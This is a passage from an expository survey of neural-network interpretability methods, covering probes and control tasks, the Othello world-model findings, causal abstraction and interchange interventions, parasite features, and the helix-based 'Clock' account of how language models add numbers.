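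Parisini and colleagues go further and regard a fall in accuracy after corrections as proof of leakage in an ordinary bottleneck, though they accept that the absence of a fall proves nothing. Their inference is reasonable when someone corrects every concept and the head is known to work with true concept values, but it is too strong for partial corrections. As Verghese and colleagues point out, changing one concept without the related ones can create a combination absent from the head's training data, even if the concept set is complete. This could happen if a user sets "black wings" to true and leaves "brown wings" true.

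The way the program applies a correction can also matter. Some of Koh and colleagues' bird models used unbounded scores for the concepts, so there was no obvious number to enter for "yes". The researchers entered the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. A version that used probabilities for the same birds and traits was less accurate before correction but responded better to corrections.

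Finally, the "true" value used to correct a concept may itself be wrong. Correcting a network to agree with the specialists who mistake a harmless shadow for disease could make its predictions of illness worse, even when the list of concepts is complete and no information has leaked.

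## What does a probe show when the variable it looks for is badly drawn?

A concept bottleneck has a human vocabulary built into it, whereas a probe applies one to a network that is already trained. The probe's *accuracy*, the share of new inputs on which its output matches the researcher's labels, depends on what the activations contain, how much computation the probe can do, and how the researcher defined the variable behind the labels. A badly drawn variable can make a good probe fail, but it can also leave the accuracy high.

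### Probes that do the work themselves

Suppose a network stores a and b, the last digits of two numbers, as two activations, and never computes a carry. The carry is 1 exactly when a + b ≥ 10, so a probe that adds the two activations and compares the total with a threshold will still predict it perfectly. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

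Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train the same probe on a second task, called a *control task*, whose answers the network cannot have learned. In a control task for parts of speech, every word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

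| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest could have reached most of its 97.3% accuracy by memorising words, so that accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

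Control tasks have their own faults. A control task gives each word the same tag everywhere, even a word like "love", which is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this can make the task nearly trivial and unlike natural language. It proposes altering the activations instead of the labels, though Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show that the two methods are equivalent for choosing a probe. Activations also contain the identity of each word, so they can help a probe predict random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite.

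Researchers still use control tasks, and many now prefer linear probes because they are less able to solve the problem themselves. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason for using them, and adds that nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that a probe's failure is informative only if the test had enough statistical power to detect the variable.

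None of this checks whether the variable is the right one. The carry probe has only two weights and a threshold, so it could not memorise random labels for the hundred possible pairs of digits. It would therefore look highly selective even though the network has no carry.

### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 tiles, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. The network never received a board or the rules, yet its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty.

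Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer. The best rate on an untrained copy of the network was 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained copy, so the probes were not simply computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

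In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to show whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the lowest error at any layer of the same trained network.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
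| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains the table. For an occupied tile, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then

b = m × t

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of what the network stores. If the network stores m and t, and each is equally often +1 and −1 whatever the value of the other, their product is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the two. The probe can therefore identify empty tiles but can only guess the colour of occupied ones. On average, 47% of tiles are occupied in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would have an error rate of 23.5%. The two observed error rates are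 on either side of that figure.

The two linear probes that Nanda and colleagues compared have the same formula and number of weights and read the same activations, but they use different labels. A longer search for better weights could not have made the probe for "black" and "white" work well, just as a better value of β could not have made O'Hagan's straight line curve. The nonlinear probe succeeded because it was flexible enough to convert the network's variables into the human ones, so its accuracy hid the vocabulary's poor fit. Similarly, a β that varied with effort could compensate for the friction.

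"Black" and "white" are still true of the discs. They are only a poor way to describe this network, and even that is partly a matter of convenience, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two vocabularies. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point about gravity. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one neuron holds the square of the distance between them. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law. So "nonlinear" describes how a network relates to a chosen variable, and a researcher who finds a nonlinear encoding has some reason to try defining the variable differently.

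Even the labels "mine" and "yours" don't cover everything the network encodes about the board. Nanda and colleagues found that it also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and that late in the game it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. With few empty tiles left, it may not need the full board to compute them.

### Rival grammars

Everybody agrees on what a correct Othello board is, but linguists disagree about the correct analysis of a sentence, so a probe for grammar always looks for the structure that a particular theory assigns.

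In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", a scheme called Universal Dependencies makes "chased" the head of the sentence and attaches "room" directly to it. A rival, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, makes "has" the head and puts "from" between "chased" and "room". Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, probed ELMo and BERT for both schemes in 13 languages. Their probe learns a matrix B so that, for two words with activations hᵢ and hⱼ,

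‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of steps between the words in the tree

and a second matrix that gives each word's depth. Together these determine which word is attached to which.

On BERT, the first scheme, Universal Dependencies, scored 3 to 4 percentage points higher on average. To check whether the second scheme was harder to learn, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on both, and these did about equally well (89.9% and 89.6%). But the second scheme also produces taller trees, and across languages the extra height had a correlation of 0.82 with the first scheme's advantage. A probe that represents trees as distances might do better with flat trees whatever the network contains, and the parser results can't rule this out because parsers work differently. Comparing two grammars is fairer than testing one alone, but the gap is only weak evidence that BERT prefers Universal Dependencies,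 and it isn't evidence about which grammar is right.

Sometimes the choice of vocabulary changes the finding while barely changing the score. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, and linguists have several inventories of them. PropBank numbers the roles, VerbNet names about thirty general ones such as Agent, and FrameNet has specific ones such as Buyer and Seller. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, labelled the same English sentences in all three. The probes were right for 96% of roles with PropBank (5 labels to choose from), 94% with VerbNet (23 labels) and 92% with FrameNet (189 labels).

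Each probe also learned how much weight to give each layer of BERT. For the verb, the PropBank probe relied on the layers that a syntax probe uses, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on earlier layers that identify the word. Someone who used only PropBank would have concluded that BERT handles this task in the same layers as syntax. The German PropBank labels gave results like FrameNet's, probably because their makers converted them from FrameNet labels. A conclusion about where a network does something can therefore depend on how an annotation project was run.

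Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, withheld the human categories. Their probe learns only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, but has to answer it through 32 unlabelled classes:

P(yes) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ · x))

Here x is built from the activations, wᵢ is the weight vector for class i, and σ turns the total into a probability. The answer is yes if any class scores highly. Two extra terms in training favor probes that use many classes and assign each phrase firmly to one of them.

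Some familiar categories appeared, such as people in ELMo and dates in BERT. Linguists separate cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but both networks grouped small cardinals with ordinals and kept numbers above roughly seven separate from both. Agreement with the human scheme for named entities was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary probe trained on the human labels reached 0.87. So an ordinary probe can fit a scheme well even if the activations group more readily in another way.

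For semantic roles, BERT's classes were equivalent to about 19 equally common categories, compared with about 9 for the human labels. The method encourages the use of many classes, which could inflate the count, but in the other three tasks the count was close to the human one or well below it. PropBank's numbered labels also mean different things with different verbs, so the extra classes may be separating roles that a single label had combined. A recognisable class is good evidence that BERT distinguishes that category, because nobody supplied the class. Michael and colleagues warn that their method can miss categories that are there, so a missing class is not evidence that BERT lacks the category.

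### The labelled examples

Choosing different examples of a concept can change the concept even if its name stays the same. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one network that recognises scenes in photographs, using two sets of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. One method names individual neurons after the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two sets, including one that was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

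They also trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each set. The probes recognised the concepts reasonably well, with an average ROC-AUC above 85%. Yet the two directions found for the same word had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is because the two sets contain different mixtures of images. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

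This resembles the parameter drift of the simple machine, though the comparison is an inference. Drift is weaker evidence of a badly drawn concept here, because a probe with hundreds of weights can often separate a limited set of examples along many nearly unrelated directions. Two probes may therefore disagree even if neither dataset draws the concept badly. The disagreement does show that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to justify calling its direction "the network's concept of a dog". A dataset also limits which concepts are candidates. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* notes that a method that depends on annotated images can miss any concept that nobody annotated.

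### How a false variable gets a good score

Suppose the harmless shadow the specialists look for on X-rays happens to agree with a real sign of disease in 95% of patients. If a network's activations contain the real sign, a probe trained on the specialists' labels can be 95% accurate by detecting that sign, even if the activations contain nothing about the shadow. The probe would also pass a control task, because the real sign helps it predict the specialists' labels but not random ones.

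Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built probes for false variables. They trained an ordinary probe to detect, say, horses in photographs, and collected 50 pictures that it had wrongly accepted as showing a horse. They then trained a second probe to detect pictures like those. Across 148 concepts, the second kind of probe recognised the real concept 74% of the time, despite having had no example of it, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. This makes the ordinary probes' accuracy look much less impressive, although some of what the wrong pictures share with the right ones may be a legitimate part of the concept, since a cow also has four legs and a coat.

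Perfect accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Let T be the variable a researcher wants and N one that tends to accompany it, each either 0 or 1. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares two scores:

s₁ = T  s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every input with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every input with T = 0 scores at most α. Both scores therefore have a perfect ROC-AUC, because they rank all positive cases above all negative ones, but s₂ also changes when only N changes.

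Klein found such mixtures in probes on two language models. In one test, the probes classified the service described in restaurant reviews as good or bad, and in 90% of the training reviews the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service. For one of the models, Klein selected the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one. Rewriting only what a review said about the food moved these probes' service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. In another test, also among equally accurate probes, changing a person's gender in a short biography moved the "surgeon or nurse" score by 9% to 42% of the corresponding gap.

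The main cause was the training data. When Klein trained probes on data in which the two variables were unrelated, most of the systematic effect disappeared, though less completely for the restaurant reviews. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes still work when the correlation between concepts is as high as about 0.5, but degrade beyond that. Two evenly split variables that match 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.8, well above that level.

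Recent work on safety and language has found the same problem outside such controlled tests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language learners' proficiency tended to pick up the language and topic of the essays. Probes for truth have failed on sentences containing a negation, which is partly why *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes performance on data unlike the training data.

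### Comparisons that expose it

If someone has thought of a rival variable, the simplest comparison is to train the same kind of probe on both. In the X-ray example, a probe for the real sign could be 100% accurate where the probe for the shadow reached 95%. The gap was far larger in Othello. However, the rivals have to be equally easy for the probe, which is hard to arrange with the grammars, because one scheme has taller trees than the other, and one role inventory has 189 labels where another has 5.

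A sharper comparison uses only the inputs on which the two variables disagree. For the 5% of patients whose shadow and real sign disagree, a probe that reads the real sign gets the shadow wrong every time. Klein tried choosing probes by their performance on such cases. This reduced sensitivity to the accompanying variable wherever the usual choice had been sensitive to it, and the average loss of ROC-AUC was at most 0.012. The score on these cases isn't useful on its own, because a probe that reads the accompanying variable and inverts it would also get a perfect score.

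Even a successful probe may have found information that the network encodes but doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the board could be read linearly from the activations of single-layer Othello networks, but that this representation had no causal effect on their choice of the next move. In a four-layer network, it did affect the choice.

Finding this out takes an intervention. Researchers usually delete the direction that a probe found and check whether the network performs worse, but this test is unreliable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why with activations that store a variable y twice, as h = (y, y). Deleting the first copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, but the variable is still present either way. In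 a small network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy on the task by nearly a third, yet a refitted probe was still 100% accurate.

Jiang instead keeps deleting directions until no linear probe beats guessing, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained networks, this removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy on the task, while random deletions removed under 3%. But deletion can't separate two correlated variables. Removing everything that predicts the specialists' shadow would also remove the real sign. The network would get worse, and the specialists would take this as proof that it relies on the shadow.

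The intervention has to change one variable and leave the other alone, as the activation swaps used in causal abstraction try to do. The first Othello interventions changed both. Li and colleagues edited the activations until their nonlinear probe reported a disc of the other colour, and the network's errors about which moves were then legal fell from 2.7 per position to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector. The two results are almost the same because, on any given turn, flipping a disc's colour also flips whether it is "mine" or "yours". The two vocabularies lead to different predictions only when the turn changes. Adding a vector that meant "black" would produce a black disc whoever was about to move, whereas adding one that means "mine" should produce a black disc on Black's turn and a white one on White's.

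## Can causal abstraction reject a wrong theory of the network?

Flipping an Othello disc could not distinguish between "black" and "mine", because both vocabularies led to the same prediction. Causal abstraction requires a researcher to work out such predictions in advance, because the network's answer after each swap has to match the algorithm's. A wrong theory ought to fail this test, but whether it does depends on how flexible the alignment map is allowed to be.

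### Swapping one variable

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 until it made no mistakes. One theory is that the network adds the first two numbers, P = X + Y, and then adds the third to get the answer, P + Z.

An *interchange intervention* tests the theory with a pair of sums, for example 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 1 + 5:

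1. Run the algorithm on the second sum, which gives P = 7.
2. Run the algorithm on the first sum, but set P to 7. The answer changes from 9 to 7 + 4 = 11.
3. Run the network on the second sum and record the activations that supposedly hold P.
4. Run the network on the first sum, replace those activations with the recorded ones, and let the network finish.

The network passes if it now answers 11. Other theories about what the swapped activations hold lead to other answers:

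| Swapped activations hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| X | 13 |
| Y | 7 |
| Z | 10 |
| X + Y | 11 |
| Y + Z | 8 |
| X + Z | 14 |
| X + Y + Z | 12 |

This pair separates all seven theories. A pair such as 2 + 3 + 4 and 3 + 2 + 4 would be nearly useless, because X + Y is 5 in both sums and the predicted answer stays at 9.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree) / (all swaps)

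The researcher still has to find the activations that hold P, and a network may spread one variable over hundreds of them. *Distributed alignment search* looks for directions in the space of activations instead of single activations. If R is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_source − R·h_base)

Here h_base comes from the sum that the network is working on and h_source from the other sum. The formula replaces the base's values along the chosen directions with the source's values and leaves everything else unchanged. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

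Using 256 directions, Pîslar and colleagues could locate X, Y and Z separately up to the fourth layer of GPT-2 small. By layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, X + Y fitted better than Y + Z or X + Z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use Z when it reaches Y. Even X + Y did not fit perfectly.

The theory that the activations hold X + Y + Z had perfect IIA in every layer, but this doesn't show how the network adds. If a swap replaces everything that affects the answer, the network must give the source's answer, whatever its method. Pîslar and colleagues call this theory the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps.

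### Measuring a partial match

When the expected answer is 11, IIA counts 12 and 30 as equal failures. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far apart the answers are. Their main example pairs a climate model that has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific with a much simpler model that has one variable for wind and one for temperature. A function τ translates states of the detailed model into states of the simple one.

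Suppose someone changes the winds in the detailed model. There are two routes to a result in the simple model's terms. One is to run the detailed model and translate its result. The other is to translate the change and then run the simple model. If the routes always agree, the simple model is an exact abstraction. Otherwise its error is

d = max distance( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(u′, i′) )

where M_L is the detailed model, M_H is the simple one, u is the background conditions, i is the intervention, and u′ and i′ are their translations. The maximum is over all permitted interventions and conditions. (The full definition also uses the most favourable translation of the background conditions.) If d is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction.

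This error and IIA can rank the same networks in opposite orders. Suppose one network that does addition gets 99 of 100 swaps right and is off by 10 on the other, while a second network is off by 1 on every swap. The first network has the better IIA, at 99% compared with zero, but the second has the smaller worst error, at 1 compared with 10.

Neither ranking is right for every purpose, and Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the user. They also define versions that use the average error, or the probability that the error exceeds some limit. A worst case can come from an intervention that nobody would make. For example, one could "set a room to 70°F" by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a simple model of room temperature would then predict badly. So another version weights each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the simple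 one.

The link with calibration is again an inference. The smallest d over all the permitted translations corresponds to the discrepancy, and any amount above that minimum is parameter error. Permitting more translations can lower the minimum but cannot raise it.

### When every algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, so it finds a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. Networks store some things in curved forms, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof covers swaps of values that a real input can produce, which are the swaps researchers make in practice.

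The assumptions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as sentences and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

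A flexible enough map can make a network that adds without carrying appear to carry. Since no two sums produce the same activations, the map can identify the sum from them, compute the carry itself, and put it in a slot labelled "carry". After a swap, the map must turn the altered slots back into activations, and it can produce ones for which the network gives the altered answer. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the network and its activations.

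A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so they also ran experiments. In one task, a small three-layer network had to judge whether (x₁ = x₂) and (x₃ = x₄) are both true or both false. With rotations, the two comparisons were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third, which suggests where the network does its comparing. With flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even on networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80%.

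The other task uses sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a pen to", where the next word should be "Ana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names recur. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size.

A language model with random weights cannot do this task, so the theorem, which assumes the model answers correctly, does not apply to it. The maps had learned the task and used the network to carry information. The maps also aligned the algorithm with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with the random versions.

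For the comparison task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies x₁ and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They think the map was too small, since x₁ does seem to be in the activations. A low IIA with a flexible map can therefore come from failed training, so it isn't safe grounds for rejecting a theory either.

### Parasite features

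Going back to rotations and other linear maps rules out the most elaborate constructions. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that linear maps can also make a false theory pass the test.

Their thought experiment begins with a language model that correctly matches verbs to subjects, writing "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". Someone adds a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior does not change. The false theory is that gender decides the verb, with "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman".

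An example with invented numbers shows how this theory can appear to work. Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". A second activation controls the verb, giving "is" below zero and "are" above it, and it is −0.5 for both subjects because both are singular. The two sentences then have activations (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). A rotation can pick out the direction halfway between the two activation axes. Swapping along that direction from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 0.5). The network now outputs "are", as the false theory predicts, even though the gender neuron still affects nothing. The verb changed because the swap added half of the gender difference to the activation that controls it.

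Sutter and colleagues call the direction that separates the inputs the *discriminative direction* and the direction that changes the output the *steering direction*. A *parasite feature* is the feature a map finds when it joins two such directions that the network uses independently.

A general linear map can do this more easily than a rotation. For a swap along one direction of the map, the formula is

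h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w

The vector r determines what the map reads from the two inputs, and w determines what it writes. With a rotation, r and w must be the same, but a general linear map can use different vectors and amplify what it reads. If the gender neuron in the example were only ±0.4, the best rotation would raise the verb activation from −0.5 to −0.1, and the network would still output "is". A linear map could read the difference of 0.8, double it, and raise the activation to 1.1.

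Their theorem gives conditions under which amplification works. It is simplest when the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose that inputs of different kinds are at least 2D apart along the discriminative direction, and inputs of the same kind at most s apart. If the map multiplies differences by λ, a swap between kinds moves the activations by at least 2Dλ along the steering direction, and a swap within a kind moves them by at most sλ. Let t be the distance from zero beyond which the output is settled, m the farthest that any input lies from zero, and g the shortest distance from any input to a threshold. Swaps between kinds have to cross, so 2Dλ must exceed m + t. Swaps within a kind must not, so sλ must be less than g. A suitable λ exists whenever

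(m + t) / 2D < g / s

The condition requires the two kinds of input to form tight, well-separated clusters and the network to have some direction that controls the output. The clusters need not be related to the output. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions because a rotation cannot amplify.

They then looked for the nonsensical gender rule in real language models. Their map rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to only two coordinates, so it is barely more flexible than a rotation. With this map, gender strongly controlled the verb in many layers of Pythia-1B. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, swaps multiplied the odds of the verb form that fits the rule by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the plain rotation did just as well, with a factor of about 13 compared with 12 for their map. So restricting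 the map to rotations doesn't reliably exclude parasites.

### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

Nobody would believe the gender rule, so finding it does little harm. The school method of addition is easier to believe. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller and colleagues includes the carry as a variable that a language model might plausibly use. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not. If a researcher replaces the carry in the first sum with the one from the second, a network that uses the school method should answer 81.

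A search over rotations found no such variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model that gets about 99% of these sums right. A search with the slightly more flexible map did find one in layer 20, and swapping its value changed the tens digit as the school method predicts. By the usual standard, this would count as evidence that Llama carries when it adds.

Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two-dimensional subspace the map had found. Accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is a little larger than a random deletion would usually cause, but it means only about three more wrong sums in a thousand. Of the hundred possible pairs of last digits, 45 need a carry, so a network that relied on this subspace for carrying should have made far more mistakes.

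Deletion has a known weakness because other parts of a network can make up for the loss. In a second check that avoids this problem, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. If that number is 7, for instance, the swap from 18 + 11 should turn 91 into 84. No sensible method of addition works like that, yet for every number the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time.

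This is the more damaging result, because it shows that the theory would have passed the test whether or not Llama carries. Sutter and colleagues point out that Llama could still store a carry in a nonlinear form that their map did not find.

### How language models do add

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives direct evidence for a different method. It studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and reports that the activations for a number a are close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a dial that goes round once every T steps. Together with the straight line for a, the dials form a kind of helix.

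A network with such dials can add by turning them. For 47 + 38, the dial with T = 10 turns by 7 tenths of a turn and then by 8 tenths, and ends at 5 tenths, which gives the last digit. The dial with T = 100 turns by 47 hundredths and then by 38 hundredths, and ends at 85 hundredths. The network does this without carrying from the units to the tens. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name that earlier researchers gave to a similar method in much smaller networks. Claude adds in a similar way, with the last digit and the rough size of the answer on separate paths.

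To test whether the networks use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with one number altered, then replaced the activations for that number with a helix fitted to the original number. The helix scored 7.21 on their measure of how far this restored the original answer. The original activations scored 8.34, the nine directions that best summarise the activations scored 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix scored 3.09. Deleting the helix from a number's activations hurt addition about as much as deleting those activations entirely. By contrast, Llama could add almost perfectly without the supposed carry.

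The helix also passed a check that flexible alignment maps fail. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the numbers in a scrambled order, it no longer had a causal effect on the answers. The formula is too rigid to fit arbitrary data, so its good fit to the correct order is evidence about the network.

The comparison with the carry is not exact. Most of the detailed work was on GPT-J, and one deletion was at the numbers while the other was at the end of the prompt. All three models appear to build a helix for the answer, but it explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the others'. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods in the same network, and other researchers have argued that language models add with many small heuristics. Still, a network that adds with the Clock does not need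 a carry, which makes the parasitic reading of the carry more likely.

The school theory is partly right. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that decimal digits are themselves a helix of this kind, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The pupil and the network therefore share the units digit as a variable, but they get from the digits to the answer in different ways.

### Theories that hold for some inputs

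A theory can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm may describe the network on most inputs, or it may be misleading on all of them and the swaps succeed for other reasons. Pîslar and colleagues try to tell these cases apart by assigning different algorithms to different inputs. A combined theory could be that GPT-2 small adds X + Y first when X is small and Y + Z first when X is medium, with no claim about the remaining inputs, which are assigned the trivial model.

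For a theory that can assign different inputs to different causal models, *faithfulness* is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and *strength* is the share of inputs it assigns to a nontrivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no strength. Using a single detailed algorithm for every input gives full strength, usually with lower faithfulness.

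The procedure starts by testing each algorithm on every pair of inputs, in both directions. The addition task has 1,000 inputs, since each of its three numbers can take ten values. For each algorithm, the procedure ranks the inputs by how often their swaps succeed, then adds them to a set one by one as long as the set's average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) meets a chosen threshold. It keeps the algorithm with the largest set, removes those inputs, and repeats the process with the rest.

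Combinations covered more of the addition task than single algorithms did when the threshold was 90% or higher. A second task uses true-or-false expressions such as "not (X and not Y)" and has only 64 inputs. At a threshold of 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of these inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

At a threshold of 80%, every algorithm covered all 64 inputs, including algorithms that disagree about the intermediate steps. An IIA of 80% on this task therefore can't distinguish between them. The answer is always true or false, so two algorithms will often agree by chance, and many swaps don't change the answer. An IIA is informative only when compared with a rival theory's IIA on the same swaps.

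The gain in coverage also has a drawback, because Pîslar and colleagues choose the inputs for each algorithm by looking at which swaps succeed, much as the engineer could let β vary with effort until the straight line fitted the machine. There are only 64 inputs, so there are no new ones to test the choice on. A combined theory would be more convincing if a person could state a rule for which inputs belong to each algorithm, such as "X is no greater than 3", and if that rule also held for a newly trained network.

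### Rival accounts of the same network

Theories can contradict each other even when each passes its own tests, as happened with theories of networks that learned to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging things, such as one of the 120 ways to reorder five cards. Doing one permutation after another always has the same result as some single permutation, and a small network with one hidden layer can learn to take two permutations and output that single one.

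*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) explains such networks with matrices. A matrix can represent each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. On this account, the network learns the matrices, multiplies them and converts the product back into a permutation. The paper supports this account with four lines of evidence.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up and found what they took to be a different algorithm. On their account, each neuron deals with a set of permutations called a coset, such as all those that put card 1 in position 5. The neuron receives one number from each of the two permutations, and each number can take only five values. The numbers add up to zero exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's set. If the first permutation contributes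 4 and the second −4, the combined permutation is in the set, but if they contribute 4 and 2, it is not. There are 25 ways to pair a card with a position, and one such signal for each is enough to identify any of the 120 permutations. They also tested their account with causal experiments. They concluded that it is very hard to be confident of an interpretation even when the task is this simple.

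Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices move a small set of vectors around among themselves. For five cards, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. The number that a neuron receives from permutation x has the form

bᵀρ(x)a

where ρ(x) is the matrix for x, b is one of the five vectors, and a is fixed. Applying the matrix to b (strictly, its transpose) always gives another of the five, so the number can take only five values, one for each coset. Chughtai and colleagues had found the matrices, and Stander and colleagues had found the five values that the matrices produce.

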